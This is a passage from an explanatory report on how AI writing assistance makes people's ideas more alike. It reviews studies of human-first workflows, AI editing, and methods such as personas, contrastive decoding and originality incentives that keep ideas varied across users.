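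Dong and Yakura conclude that the best workflow for the group conflicts with individuals' interests. For native speakers, the conflict looks milder than this conclusion suggests. Their aptness and explanation scores improved by practically the same amount whether they used AI for ideation or refinement. In a direct comparison of the two AI groups, refinement scored only 1.3 points lower on novelty and surprise, and the difference was not significant. The gains from AI ideation were also largest for weak metaphors, so a writer with good ideas loses little by starting with them. Among native speakers, novelty and surprise rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the distribution and 4.5 near the top. Among non-native writers, these scores rose only in roughly the bottom fifth.

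Refinement has less to offer non-native writers, since it brought them no clear improvement over working without AI. The exception was refinement in their own language, the only form of assistance associated with both higher ratings and a more diverse pool than unaided writing. This result comes from a few dozen people who chose to work that way.

### One person in an automated process

Many writing tools now do far more than suggest ideas, and a person may contribute only one step while the model does the rest. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested which step that should be. They set up relays in which one contributor planned a short story, a second wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Each contributor was either a different person or a separate call to GPT-4 Turbo. The data cover 333 people and 427 story versions, with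 23 to 29 relays in each condition.

Stories from all-human relays had an average diversity of 0.53, measured by pairwise distance among stories on the same prompt, while stories from all-AI relays scored 0.19. Independent raters, however, found the AI stories more creative, giving them 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories. The researchers then assigned one role to people and the rest to GPT-4 Turbo.

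| What people did | Diversity of the final stories | Share of the lost diversity recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all AI) | 0.19 | none |
| Reviewed the AI's drafts | 0.21 | about 7% |
| Wrote the story from an AI plan | 0.28 | about 26% |
| Planned the story | 0.36 | about 49% |
| Revised the AI's drafts | 0.40 | about 62% |
| Everything (all human) | 0.53 | all |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the averages. They are approximate because the averages for the all-human and all-AI relays may cover every version of a story, not just the final one.

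In the human-first condition, a person planned the story and GPT-4 Turbo did all the writing, reviewing and revising that followed. The human plan alone recovered about half of the lost diversity. Raters' creativity scores for these stories did not differ significantly from those for the all-AI stories, but each condition had so few relays that the study could have missed a modest drop.

The most informative comparison is with people who wrote from an AI plan, since it reverses the order of person and model. The first drafts from the two conditions were about equally diverse, but over two rounds of AI revision, stories from human plans lost 0.04 in diversity, while human-written stories based on AI plans lost 0.076. A further analysis suggests a reason. GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded or elaborated what was already in a story, whereas human contributors more often removed or transformed parts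 of the plot. The model therefore tended to keep the plot, which is nearly all a plan contains, but it replaced the wording, which may have held much of what was distinctive in a person's draft.

People who revised the AI's drafts also preserved diversity, at least as much as people who planned before the AI wrote, because no AI stage followed to smooth out their changes. The comparison somewhat favours revising, since each relay had two human revisers but only one human planner. The stories people revised also had the lowest average creativity rating of the four mixed conditions, 4.54, though this was not significantly lower than the rating for all-AI stories. When Li and colleagues combined creativity and diversity into one score, planning scored highest if diversity made up between about a fifth and a half of the total, and revising scored highest if it made up more.

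Reviewing did almost nothing to preserve diversity. Reviewers could only comment, and GPT-4 Turbo, which did the revising, rarely made much use of their comments. Reviewers also enjoyed the work less than writers did. This is a problem for tools in which the model drafts and the person checks, because they give the user roughly the role that protected diversity least.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the researchers ran it with settings that make its output more repetitive than usual. When they reran the all-AI relays with more randomness, the stories became more diverse, but still less so than the human ones. The size of the gap and the percentages in the table would therefore change with another model or setting.

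The experiments also show how hard it is to ensure that people really go first. Li and colleagues discarded 40 of the 467 stories they collected because someone had used AI or pasted in text, either in that story or in an earlier one it built on. Several participants in different relays had submitted the same off-topic story about a dragon and a world without pain, presumably from a common outside source. Dong and Yakura's software ended 65 sessions in which writers repeatedly switched to another window. An employer or teacher who requires people to enter their own idea first will often have no such checks, and a user in a hurry can get an idea from a different chatbot and enter it as her own.

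### When the model edits a human draft

In the editing comparison by Abdulhai and colleagues, students finished their essays on self-driving cars before any model saw them, but all three models still moved the essays in much the same direction. This happened even though editing should be the safest way to use AI, since someone with a finished draft has gone as far as possible in forming her ideas first.

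The researchers tried five kinds of instruction, from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay. Expanding or completing an essay changed it most. But even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31–56% and increased the number of adjectives by 40–87%. When students revised their own essays, the frequency of any type of word usually changed by less than 5%. The students had received the same expert comments as the models, so the comments alone can't explain the difference.

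In some essays the argument changed too. One student supported self-driving cars after raising several objections, including that other industries would lose money and that the cars can't handle every situation. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The embeddings can't measure how often a revision keeps a draft's conclusion but loses its reasons.

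A shift in the same direction also doesn't prove that texts have become more alike. If every essay moves the same distance, the gaps between them stay the same. The texts converge only if the unusual ones move further toward the rest. In Abdulhai and colleagues' maps, the revised essays did end up closer together, but a direct measure of their spread is better evidence.

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 first-person stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of oral histories. He tracked 13 features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the use of "I". All three models shifted all 13 features in the same direction, whether they were told to improve the story or just to rewrite it. Contractions fell by 31%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The stories also became somewhat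 more similar in style. After Claude's revisions, they were on average 9% closer to their stylistic center.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone made their changes 32% smaller. The instruction was most effective at reducing embellishment, such as longer words and added emotional language, and much less effective at keeping what the models tended to remove, including first-person pronouns. A user who adds this instruction will get a text that is closer to her own but still recognizably edited by the same few models.

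The meaning of these stories changed much less than their style. The average similarity between an original and its revision was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. Van Nuenen did find one change related to content. The revisions used words such as "because" and "therefore" less often, and abstract nouns and phrases like "looking back" more often, so the narrators explained less and drew more lessons. Causal words became rarer even when the model was told to preserve the author's voice.

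The two studies may differ on meaning because an editor can change more in an argument than in a personal story. In a story about a breakup, the events are fixed, and editing mostly changes how the narrator tells them. In an essay on self-driving cars, strengthening the case is a normal part of editing, and the expert comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording. The essay study also used smaller and older models. If the type of text is the main reason, AI editing would be more likely to change the meaning of political and moral writing than of personal stories.

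A person who wants to keep her own view should therefore write down her reasons as well as her conclusion before she opens the chatbot. In the metaphor experiment, the metaphors stayed diverse because writers had chosen them in advance, but the AI influenced the explanations, which they had not settled. Somebody who enters only "I oppose the new tax" leaves her reasons open to the same influence. If she also enters her reasons, asks the model for comments instead of a rewrite, and makes the final changes herself, she avoids most of the ways in which texts converged in these studies, as the people in the essay trial who only consulted the model seem to have done. This takes more work. Going first also protects only the ideas she already has, and if she then asks the model for new ones, she may get the same ones as everybody else.

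## Giving different users different suggestions

A developer can vary the model's suggestions so that two people who type the same request are less likely to get the same ideas. Users may still fixate on the first suggestion they see, but they won't all fixate on the same one. This approach also requires no extra work from users.

### Variety within a list and variety across users

Collective diversity depends on how much suggestions vary across users. Giving each user a varied list is not enough, as the earlier example of five people with the same ten ideas showed. If an assistant instead gives each user ten versions of a single idea, and a different idea to each user, the group has many ideas even though every list is repetitive.

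One way to measure that variety is the chance that two users receive the same idea. Suppose each user receives one idea, and the model gives the first idea with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂, and so on. Two users both receive the first idea with probability *p*₁ × *p*₁, so the chance that they receive the same idea, whichever it is, is

chance of a repeat = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

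If a model gives one idea half the time and each of ten others 5% of the time, the chance that two users get the same idea is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275. Dividing 1 by this figure gives the effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally likely ideas that would produce the same chance of a repeat. Here it is about 3.6, although the model gives eleven different ideas. If the model gave all eleven equally often, the chance of a repeat would fall to 0.091. This reduction requires no new ideas, because the most common idea accounts for 0.25 of the original 0.275 and the model would simply give it less often.

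*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o suggested products for college students, priced at $50 or less. The researchers measured the variety in pools of 100 ideas by average pairwise distance. The pool scored 0.679 when GPT-4o wrote its ideas in long batches, and 0.452 when it wrote each idea in a separate session. Within a batch, the model's earlier ideas are part of the text it is continuing, so it can avoid them. In a new session it starts again, often with similar ideas. Separate sessions are much closer to what happens when a hundred people each ask a chatbot for an idea, so a developer who tests an assistant by asking it for one long list will overestimate the variety its users get.

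### Why models repeat themselves and one another

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that different people know different things. A birdwatcher inventing a fitness product might think of a hiking app that follows migration routes, which would not occur to most software engineers. A model trained on the writing of both merges their knowledge into one set of probabilities and draws every user's answer from it, so it can still produce the birdwatcher's idea but rarely does.

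Training a model on people's ratings narrows its output further, and the raters' tastes may explain why. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters may tend to prefer what is familiar. If so, the model learns to give the typical answer even when several others are just as good. Researchers call this a typicality bias.

Other companies train their models on much the same text and in similar ways, so switching to another provider may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3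 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These figures make the models' ideas seem more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, note that two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20–32% of pairs above 0.8. So an average of 0.71 between two models is not evidence that they gave the same ideas. There is still some repetition, because the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But there were no answers from people to compare them with.

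*Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that did make this comparison. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave three word tasks to 102 people and 22 models from several companies. The tasks were to list creative uses for objects such as a fork, build a chain of associated words, and name ten unrelated nouns. A typical model's answers were about as original as a person's, or slightly more so. But the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's on every task, and models from the same company were the most alike.

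Mixing providers can still help a group. In the product-idea study, a pool of 25 ideas from each of four companies' models scored 0.763. The best of the four scored 0.756 alone and the worst 0.682. Ideas from students scored 0.773, which was not significantly higher than the mixed pool. So a class whose members use different assistants may well keep more variety than a class that all uses the same one. A single user who switches gains much less, because many other people already get similar answers from the new assistant. The ideas in this test came from long batches, so the mixed pool's score may overstate the variety people would see if each asked for one idea.

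### Ways to vary a model's output

The easiest setting to change is the temperature. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. If the same calculation applied to whole ideas, a temperature of 2 would cut the favourite in the example above from 50% to 24%, raise the others from 5% to 7.6% each, and reduce the chance of a repeat from 0.275 to 0.115.

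But a higher temperature makes wrong words more likely along with unusual ones. If the chance that each word is nonsensical rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 70-word product idea contains at least one such word rises from about 7% to about 50%. The useful range is narrow in practice. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the diversity of its product ideas from 0.618 to 0.679, and above 1 the text often made no sense. Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett's models also soon produced gibberish at high temperatures. Telling the models to be bold and creative did not make their answers less alike either, which is unsurprising because everyone's model received the same instruction.

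Verbalized sampling draws out rarer answers by prompting the model to list, say, five answers and estimate the probability of each. Software then picks one of the five at random and shows it to the user. A model asked for a single answer tends to give the most typical one, whereas a model asked for five gives at least four others. Schaeffer and colleagues were not testing this method, but their data suggest that lists bring out rare answers. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The responses contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 of these appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. Among the responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two users who each received one of these would both get a river about 72% of the time.

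Five of the 15 models produced most of the lists, and those five may differ from the rest in other ways. Verbalized sampling also depends on the random pick, because if the assistant shows everyone the whole list, all users see the same five answers. The probabilities a model states may not match how often it would give each answer, so software that relies on them may still pick the most common answer too often.

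Persona prompting changes the request instead. The developer writes or collects descriptions of many different people and tells the model to answer as a different one for each user. The aim is to start each session from different associations, such as those of a beekeeper for one user and a lift mechanic for another.

In a fourth method, the model writes a set of short titles, revises them to be bolder and less alike, and only then expands each into a full idea. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, a term for any prompt that makes a model work in steps. Short titles help because what a model has already written influences what it writes next. If the first idea is a detailed description of a device with sensors and progress tracking, the second is more likely to include those features too.

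### Which method addresses which cause

Deng and colleagues tested personas and draft-and-revise separately and together. In their first study, 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each produced ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. For their main measure, the researchers had a model sort each idea by area of fitness, psychological need and form of product, using 28 categories in all. They chose this over embeddings because embedding similarity depends so much on wording. Two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while GPT-4o's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app.

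The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of the three categories, and GPT-4o's covered 89. GPT-4o reached 164 when given the personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs. It matched the human group's 208 when given ordinary personas picked at random from a public collection of invented people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Entrepreneurs may work less well because people write about them together and in similar terms. In the metaphor experiment described earlier, simulated writers fell well short of the human pool, but their descriptions were mostly demographic facts, whereas the ordinary personas have particular jobs and interests.

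The study also showed that the model's lack of variety came from starting its sessions with similar ideas. Within a session, GPT-4o without a persona ranged as widely as a person did, with both adding about 1.02 new categories per idea. However, the first ideas from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7 categories on average, compared with 14.3 for ten people. Ordinary personas raised the model's figure to 14.1, but they also narrowed each session to 0.88 new categories per idea, probably because the model kept answering as the same character.

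Draft-and-revise, by contrast, hardly affected the first ideas but raised the rate within a session to 1.35, or to 1.07 when combined with ordinary personas, so the two methods complement each other. In a comparison of 83 people or sessions per group, plain GPT-4o produced 85 combinations, draft-and-revise 152, people 196, and draft-and-revise with ordinary personas 240. People who followed the draft-and-revise steps produced 184, so the method seems to help only models.

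Part of the advantage may come from having the model write all ten ideas at once in the draft-and-revise sessions. When the researchers had the model write them one at a time, the combined method still produced the most variety, but its lead over personas alone was smaller. The 22% advantage over people doesn't measure the quality of the ideas. For a designer who wants different users to get different ideas, personas matter more than draft-and-revise, which mainly improves the variety within each user's list.

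The methods ranked in the same order when Deng and colleagues repeated the work with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the first ideas from plain GPT-5.6 Sol were even more alike than GPT-4o's. Those from ten sessions covered only 4.2 categories, and the minimum is three because every idea has three categories. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* seems to conflict with this, as it found that most later models produced more varied pools than the GPT-4 of March 2023. But it tested different models and scored ideas from long batches. First ideas are a better guide to what separate users will receive, so newer models can't be relied on to solve the problem.

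### Product ideas under different prompts

The product-idea study compared more methods, all using GPT-4o. Its human benchmark was 200 ideas from MBA students in 2021, before chatbots could have helped them much. The table gives the average pairwise distance for each pool of ideas. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows how much of the gap between plain GPT-4o and the students each method closed.

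| Source of the ideas | Diversity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 | all |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 | about 83% |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had picked | 0.739 | about 64% |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 | about 60% |
| GPT-4o using draft-and-revise | 0.698 | about 20% |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 | about 7% |
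| GPT-4o with no special method | 0.679 | none |
| GPT-4o making its ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 | none (gap wider) |
| GPT-4o giving one idea per session | 0.452 | none (gap wider) |

The methods that did well gave the model different material that was relevant to the task, such as a design constraint that the product had to fold flat to fit in an envelope. The sonnets were different each time but had nothing to do with products, and they barely helped. Repeated requests for bolder ideas backfired because the revisions kept adding the same features, especially scents. Stranger personas, including Martians, produced ideas that were further from the students', but those ideas still clustered together.

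In the condition where people picked the problem, the researchers gave GPT-4o each of 100 student ideas, asked for ten products that solved the same problem in a different way, and chose one of the ten at random. This is a form of human-first workflow. The variety comes from the students, who had each noticed a different annoyance at college, and most of it survived even though the AI supplied every solution. However, no student worked this way, and people who know that an AI will solve whatever problem they name might put less thought into choosing one.

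Personas do not always increase variety. In another part of the same paper, the researchers reanalysed business ideas about reusing resources that GPT-4 had generated for an earlier study, with and without random personas. In all four comparisons, the ideas were more alike with the personas. In one of them, the average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.56, compared with 0.254 for people's ideas. A developer therefore needs to check that a set of personas increases variety on the task at hand. The developer should also check the quality of the ideas, which the comparison in the table did not cover.

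### Stories by people who saw varied suggestions

These experiments measured only what models write. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) tested whether varied suggestions lead people to write varied stories. They modified Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which all the suggestions came from the same few prompts and the stories became more alike.

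They first had an OpenAI model list ways writers might differ, then expanded the list into 14 categories, such as cultural background, thinking style, favourite genre and hobbies, with 4 to 20 options each. The model then combined randomly chosen options into ten personas. For example, Carlos, from the Caribbean, loves comedy and acts on a whim, while Raj, from South Asia, enjoys mythology and prefers traditional methods to digital ones. GPT-4o wrote 30 three-sentence plots in the style of each persona, 300 in total, all about an adventure on another planet.

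On a scale where 100 means identical, plots by the same persona had an average similarity of 87.4, and plots by different personas 82.9. Wan and Kalman also ran one of Doshi and Hauser's original prompts 30 times, and those plots scored 91.0. The whole difference can't be attributed to the personas, because the original prompt went to GPT-4 in 30 separate requests, whereas GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots as one list, with an instruction not to repeat earlier plots.

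Some personas added far more than others. The plots for Carlos stood out most, with sentient gummy bears, marshmallow storms and a hotel that floats away. The plots for Elena, a North American entrepreneur, stood out least, perhaps because such people are common in the model's training data. Amina, Liam, Sofia and Elena are supposed to have little in common, but the sample plots for each include an archaeologist who discovers ancient ruins or a hidden civilization.

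One hundred people in the United Kingdom then wrote eight-sentence stories. A control group wrote without AI, a second group could request one plot, and a third could request up to five. The software drew the plots at random from the 300. By the formula above, two writers who each requested one plot had a 1 in 300 chance of receiving the same one, although different plots could still be similar, as the archaeologist example shows. After excluding three people in the control group who admitted to using outside AI, Wan and Kalman had 97 stories. They measured how similar each story was to the centroid of its group, so higher numbers in the table mean less diversity.

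| Condition | Stories | Average similarity | Difference from writing alone | Same difference in Doshi and Hauser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI plots | 32 | 90.59 | – | – |
| One plot | 33 | 90.10 | −0.49 | +0.87 |
| Up to five plots | 32 | 90.23 | −0.36 | +0.72 |

With varied plots, the stories were no more alike than those of people who wrote alone. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.30 for one plot and 0.46 for five), but the study was small and could have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from those p-values, are about −1.4 to 0.4 for one plot and −1.3 to 0.6 for five. Both exclude increases in similarity as large as those Doshi and Hauser found, but not smaller ones.

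Wan and Kalman also see some evidence that varied plots can make a pool of stories more diverse than people would produce on their own. When they compared every pair of stories within a group, the one-plot stories were 1.07 points less alike than the control group's (p = 0.019). This result is fragile, because a more cautious analysis that reduced each story to a single average gave p = 0.064 for the same comparison and found no significant difference among the three groups overall (p = 0.103). The study had only about a 55% chance of detecting effects of the size it observed. Wan and Kalman describe it as a proof of concept and estimate that a proper test would need around 165 people.

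The more serious gap is that no group received uniform AI plots. The evidence that personas made the difference comes from comparing this experiment with an earlier one, which different researchers ran with an older model. Writers may have treated AI suggestions differently by the time of the later experiment. Some people in the control group may also have used AI without admitting it, which would have made the control stories more alike and the design look better than it is. A fourth group given 300 plots from a single plain prompt would have allowed a direct comparison.

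Nobody rated the stories either, so we don't know whether writers still benefit when suggestions are varied. In Doshi and Hauser's study, AI ideas made stories more novel and more useful. The most typical plot may be typical because it is easy to build a story on, and a writer given the marshmallow storms may do worse than one given a stranded astronaut. If varied suggestions help writers less, the design will still involve a conflict between helping each writer and keeping the group's ideas diverse, though a milder one.

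### When users pick the most conventional suggestion

Varied suggestions can also fail if users choose among them in the same way. When the model that gives eleven ideas equally often shows each user one idea, two users have a 0.091 chance of ending up with the same idea. If the assistant instead shows each user five of the eleven, drawn at random, and everyone picks the most conventional of the five, the chance rises to 0.31. That is higher than the 0.275 for the model that gave half its users the same idea. The most conventional of the eleven ideas appears on 5 in 11 lists and is chosen every time. The second most conventional is chosen from another 27% of lists, and the six least conventional are together chosen from fewer than 5%. With two suggestions per user, the chance that two users end up with the same idea is 0.127.

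That calculation assumes that all users agree on what is conventional and always prefer it. People do tend to prefer conventional ideas. De Freitas and colleagues describe a bias against original ideas among people who screen proposals, which grows stronger when they have many to review. In the product-idea study, the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less inclined people were to buy the product. But when Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge which of two answers to an open-ended request was better, the judges often disagreed. Real users' choices probably fall somewhere between random choice and the uniform choice in the example.

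In Wan and Kalman's experiment, the five-plot group comes closest to testing this. Its stories were slightly more alike than the one-plot group's, as one would expect if some writers passed over the odder plots, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.47). A better test would compare one suggestion with five in a much larger sample, and record which suggestions people saw and which they used.

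Until someone runs that test, a designer who wants to protect collective diversity has some reason to show each user one or two suggestions instead of a long list. But this narrows each user's own range of ideas, which is a serious drawback on political questions. Someone who asks about rent control and gets one randomly chosen argument learns less than someone who reads a neutral answer, and may not realize that other users saw a different argument. Personas add another risk on such questions, since Wan and Kalman cite an audit in which personas shifted models' biases and refusals unevenly. A safer version might give everyone the same summary of the main positions and vary only the examples and the less familiar arguments. None of the experiments here tested anything like this, because they all used stories, products, metaphors or word tasks.

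## Showing users which ideas are common and rewarding difference

Developers can also show users which ideas are common, or give them a reason to avoid those ideas. If developers only vary the suggestions without telling users, users still don't know that other people may be getting similar answers.

A chatbot user can check the grammar and logic of a paragraph it gives her, but *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) argues that nothing on the screen helps her judge whether another user would have received much the same paragraph. It cites Moon and colleagues' finding that users often didn't notice their essays converging. She also can't see how many other people use the same assistant, which matters because *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that collective diversity falls as more people adopt the same AI agent.

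A user who knows that an idea is common might have no reason to care. A student doing homework or an employee drafting a memo usually gains nothing by differing from strangers. But in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), Manish Raghavan models people who use the same tool while competing for attention or customers, so a common answer is worth less to them. In his model, the tool that serves users best when there is little competition isn't always best when there is a lot.

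### A map of common answers and a slider to avoid them

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes the Semantic Repulsion Technique, a tool that shows users a model's common answers and generates text unlike those answers.

1. The user types a request, such as one for a science-fiction premise, and the model answers it 12 times.
2. The software turns the answers into embeddings and finds their centre. The answer closest to the centre is the most typical one.
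3. The software collects up to 12 overused phrases. For stories, these are phrases that appear in at least two of the answers, such as "AI uprising". For brainstorming, it starts from a fixed list of marketing phrases, such as "game changer".
4. A two-dimensional map shows where the answers cluster, with the crowded region shaded yellow. The user can add her own draft to see how close it is.
5. The user sets a slider, and the software generates an ordinary answer and a less common one side by side, with each one's distance from the centre.

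The slider controls a method called contrastive decoding, which uses two models. Khan and Wester used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both far less capable than today's leading models. Each model gives every possible next word a score, which determines the word's probability, and the software combines the two scores:

new score = larger model's score − *λ* × smaller model's score

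Here *λ* is the slider's setting, from 0 to 1.5. Suppose the larger model gives "robot" a score of 6 and "beekeeper" a score of 4, while the smaller model gives them 5 and 1. With *λ* = 0, "robot" is about seven times as likely as "beekeeper". With *λ* = 1.2, subtracting 1.2 times the smaller model's scores from the larger model's leaves "robot" with 0 and "beekeeper" with 2.8, so "beekeeper" is about 16 times as likely. The smaller model gives high scores mainly to obvious continuations, so the subtraction favours words that only the larger model rates highly.

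But the subtraction can also favour nonsense. If a meaningless string scores −8 in the larger model and −12 in the smaller one, its new score is −8 + 14.4 = 6.4, which is higher than the scores of both real words. The fluency floor prevents this by excluding any word whose probability in the larger model is below 0.3% for stories or 1% for technical writing. The phrase penalties subtract a further 4 points from every word in the overused phrases, which makes each about 55 times less likely relative to other words. They apply to single words, so penalizing "AI uprising" also discourages "AI" elsewhere in the story.

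The slider moves the text away from what a smaller model would predict, which Khan and Wester assume is also what is common. The formula uses neither the 12 answers nor their centre. Only the phrase penalties use the 12 answers directly, so the slider is less closely connected to the map than a user would probably think.

### Distance from the common answers is not diversity

Khan and Wester compared the tool with ordinary sampling from the larger model on 30 prompts. With *λ* = 1.2, answers were 85% further from the centre of the ordinary answers on creative prompts, 119% on brainstorming prompts and 167% on technical ones. Overused phrases fell by 95%, 93% and 43%, respectively.

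The 85–167% rise is in the answers' distance from the model's usual ones, not from one another, although the paper's summary calls it an increase in "semantic diversity". If every answer shifted to the same unusual idea, this distance would rise but the answers would be no more varied. On creative prompts, the average distance between pairs of the tool's own answers rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.49, or about 22%.

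A second test shows how the two measures can diverge. The table gives its results for creative prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the larger model. A value of about 5 is typical of fluent text, and values above 1,000 indicate near-gibberish.

| Slider setting (*λ*) | Distance from the usual answers | Distance from one another | Similarity to the prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
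| 0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 73 |
| 1.8 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 118 |
| 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 151 |

At the highest setting, the answers were far from the usual ones but nearly as similar to one another as ordinary answers are. The tool's slider stops at 1.5, before most of this decline in variety, and brainstorming and technical prompts did not show the same pattern. Still, one participant in the user study worried that if people relied on AI to avoid common ideas, the uncommon ones would become saturated too.

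Khan and Wester also tested the components by switching each one on and off. On creative prompts with the fluency controls on, contrastive decoding raised the distance from the usual answers from 0.26 to 0.48. Adding phrase penalties left that distance unchanged but cut overused phrases from 0.18 to 0.04 per answer. Without the fluency controls, contrastive decoding produced the text farthest from the usual answers, at a distance of 0.93, but that text's perplexity was about 123,000.

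### What users made of the tool

Sixteen people, most of whom used AI every day, then rated four ready-made answers to each of three tasks without knowing how the software had produced them. Answers with *λ* = 1.2 scored higher than ordinary answers for usefulness (3.60 versus 3.10 out of 5) and coherence (3.92 versus 3.48). Differences across the four kinds of answer were significant for both measures but fell just short of significance for originality (p = 0.062), so readers may not notice that a text is unusual unless they are told. Eleven people said they would use these answers for at least two of the three tasks, though they might not do so in practice.

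The map was less successful. Before anyone explained it, only four of the 16 understood that the yellow region marked common answers. Six thought it marked the best ones, so the map could draw people toward the common ideas it was meant to steer them away from. Khan and Wester suggest labels that clearly distinguish "common" from "good". *Beyond One Output* (2026) proposes a different display for people who need to judge a model's range. It briefly summarizes what many outputs share and where they differ, and still lets people read the original texts.

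After the explanation, ten participants said the study had changed how they thought about AI text. One asked, "Why would I write a story that 500 other people already did!" Another wanted to see the common answers for information only and do the revising himself. But participants only rated text, so the study can't show whether a group that used the map or the slider would write more varied stories.

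### Offering unfamiliar ideas before the first image

A tool can also widen a user's choices without showing her which ideas are common. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) presents HAICo, an image-making tool that offers ideas from distant fields before the user has an image to fixate on. A user who wants a poster about spending less time on phones first sees a grid of idea cards, each with a title, a small picture and a short description. HAICo prompts its model to draw connections from areas such as mythology, history and internet culture. One card used the "interrupting cow" joke to represent breaking a phone habit. The user can edit a card, add her own or ask for more in a particular direction, then turn a card into an image and refine it through menus.

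The researchers tested HAICo on 24 people at a technology-focused university, 21 of them from computing. Each made posters on one topic with HAICo and on another with ChatGPT, and both systems used GPT-5 and the same OpenAI image models. Participants turned an average of 2.88 distinct ideas into images with HAICo and 2.04 with ChatGPT (p = 0.021), not counting ideas they only read on the cards. Raters gave the finished HAICo posters an average of 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and the ChatGPT posters 2.41, while usefulness ratings didn't differ significantly. Four of the five raters had taken part in the study, though they didn't know which system had produced each poster.

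HAICo differed from ChatGPT in many ways, so the researchers separately tested the instruction to make distant connections. They gave GPT-5 the participants' 24 opening requests, once with this instruction and once with a plain request for creative and diverse ideas, and repeated the process three times. The lists of nine ideas were significantly more varied with the instruction (p < 0.001).

Both results concern the variety of ideas one person gets. The ablation measured variety within a list, and the researchers compared each participant's posters only with her other posters, finding that these too were more varied with HAICo. Because everyone's model receives the same instruction, two people who want a poster about phones could both get the cow. Eight people made posters on each topic with each system, so the researchers could have roughly compared posters between users. Wen and colleagues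 acknowledge that tools like theirs also need to preserve diversity across users, and suggest using people's own goals and preferences to do so.

HAICo may also change how people see their part in the work. Two participants felt they were choosing among the system's ideas more than creating their own, though two others felt more in control than with ChatGPT. Five said ChatGPT was still useful when they already knew what they wanted.

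### Rewarding originality

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) left the assistant unchanged and varied what people expected to earn. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories of 250–350 words. In another, 400 wrote pitches of 100–125 words for a digital camera. In each trial, half the writers worked alone and half had a chat window with GPT-5 mini, which they had to use at least once but could otherwise use as they liked.

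Jo and Raghavan also randomly assigned one of two payment rules. Under the quality rule, anyone whose work met a standard could earn a bonus. For pitches, the bonus was $2 for full marks and $1 for a slightly lower score. Under the originality rule, writers competed for a limited number of bonuses reserved for the most original entries. The researchers actually paid everyone the same bonus, $1 for stories and $0.50 for pitches, but participants didn't know this while writing.

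In the pitch trial, the originality rule removed most of the extra similarity that AI caused. The table shows how much more similar AI-assisted pitches were to each other than pitches by people who wrote alone under the same rule, as measured with one common embedding model.

| | Quality rule | Originality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extra similarity of the AI's first drafts | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| Extra similarity of the final pitches | 0.117 | 0.030 |
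| Share of the extra similarity that remained | 68% | 19% |

By this measure, AI's effect on the final pitches was 74% smaller under the originality rule (95% confidence interval 39% to 109%). The reduction was between 66% and 79% when measured with three other general-purpose embedding models. It was only 8% and 28% with two models designed to capture writing style, with intervals that include zero, so variety probably increased more in the pitches' content than in their style.

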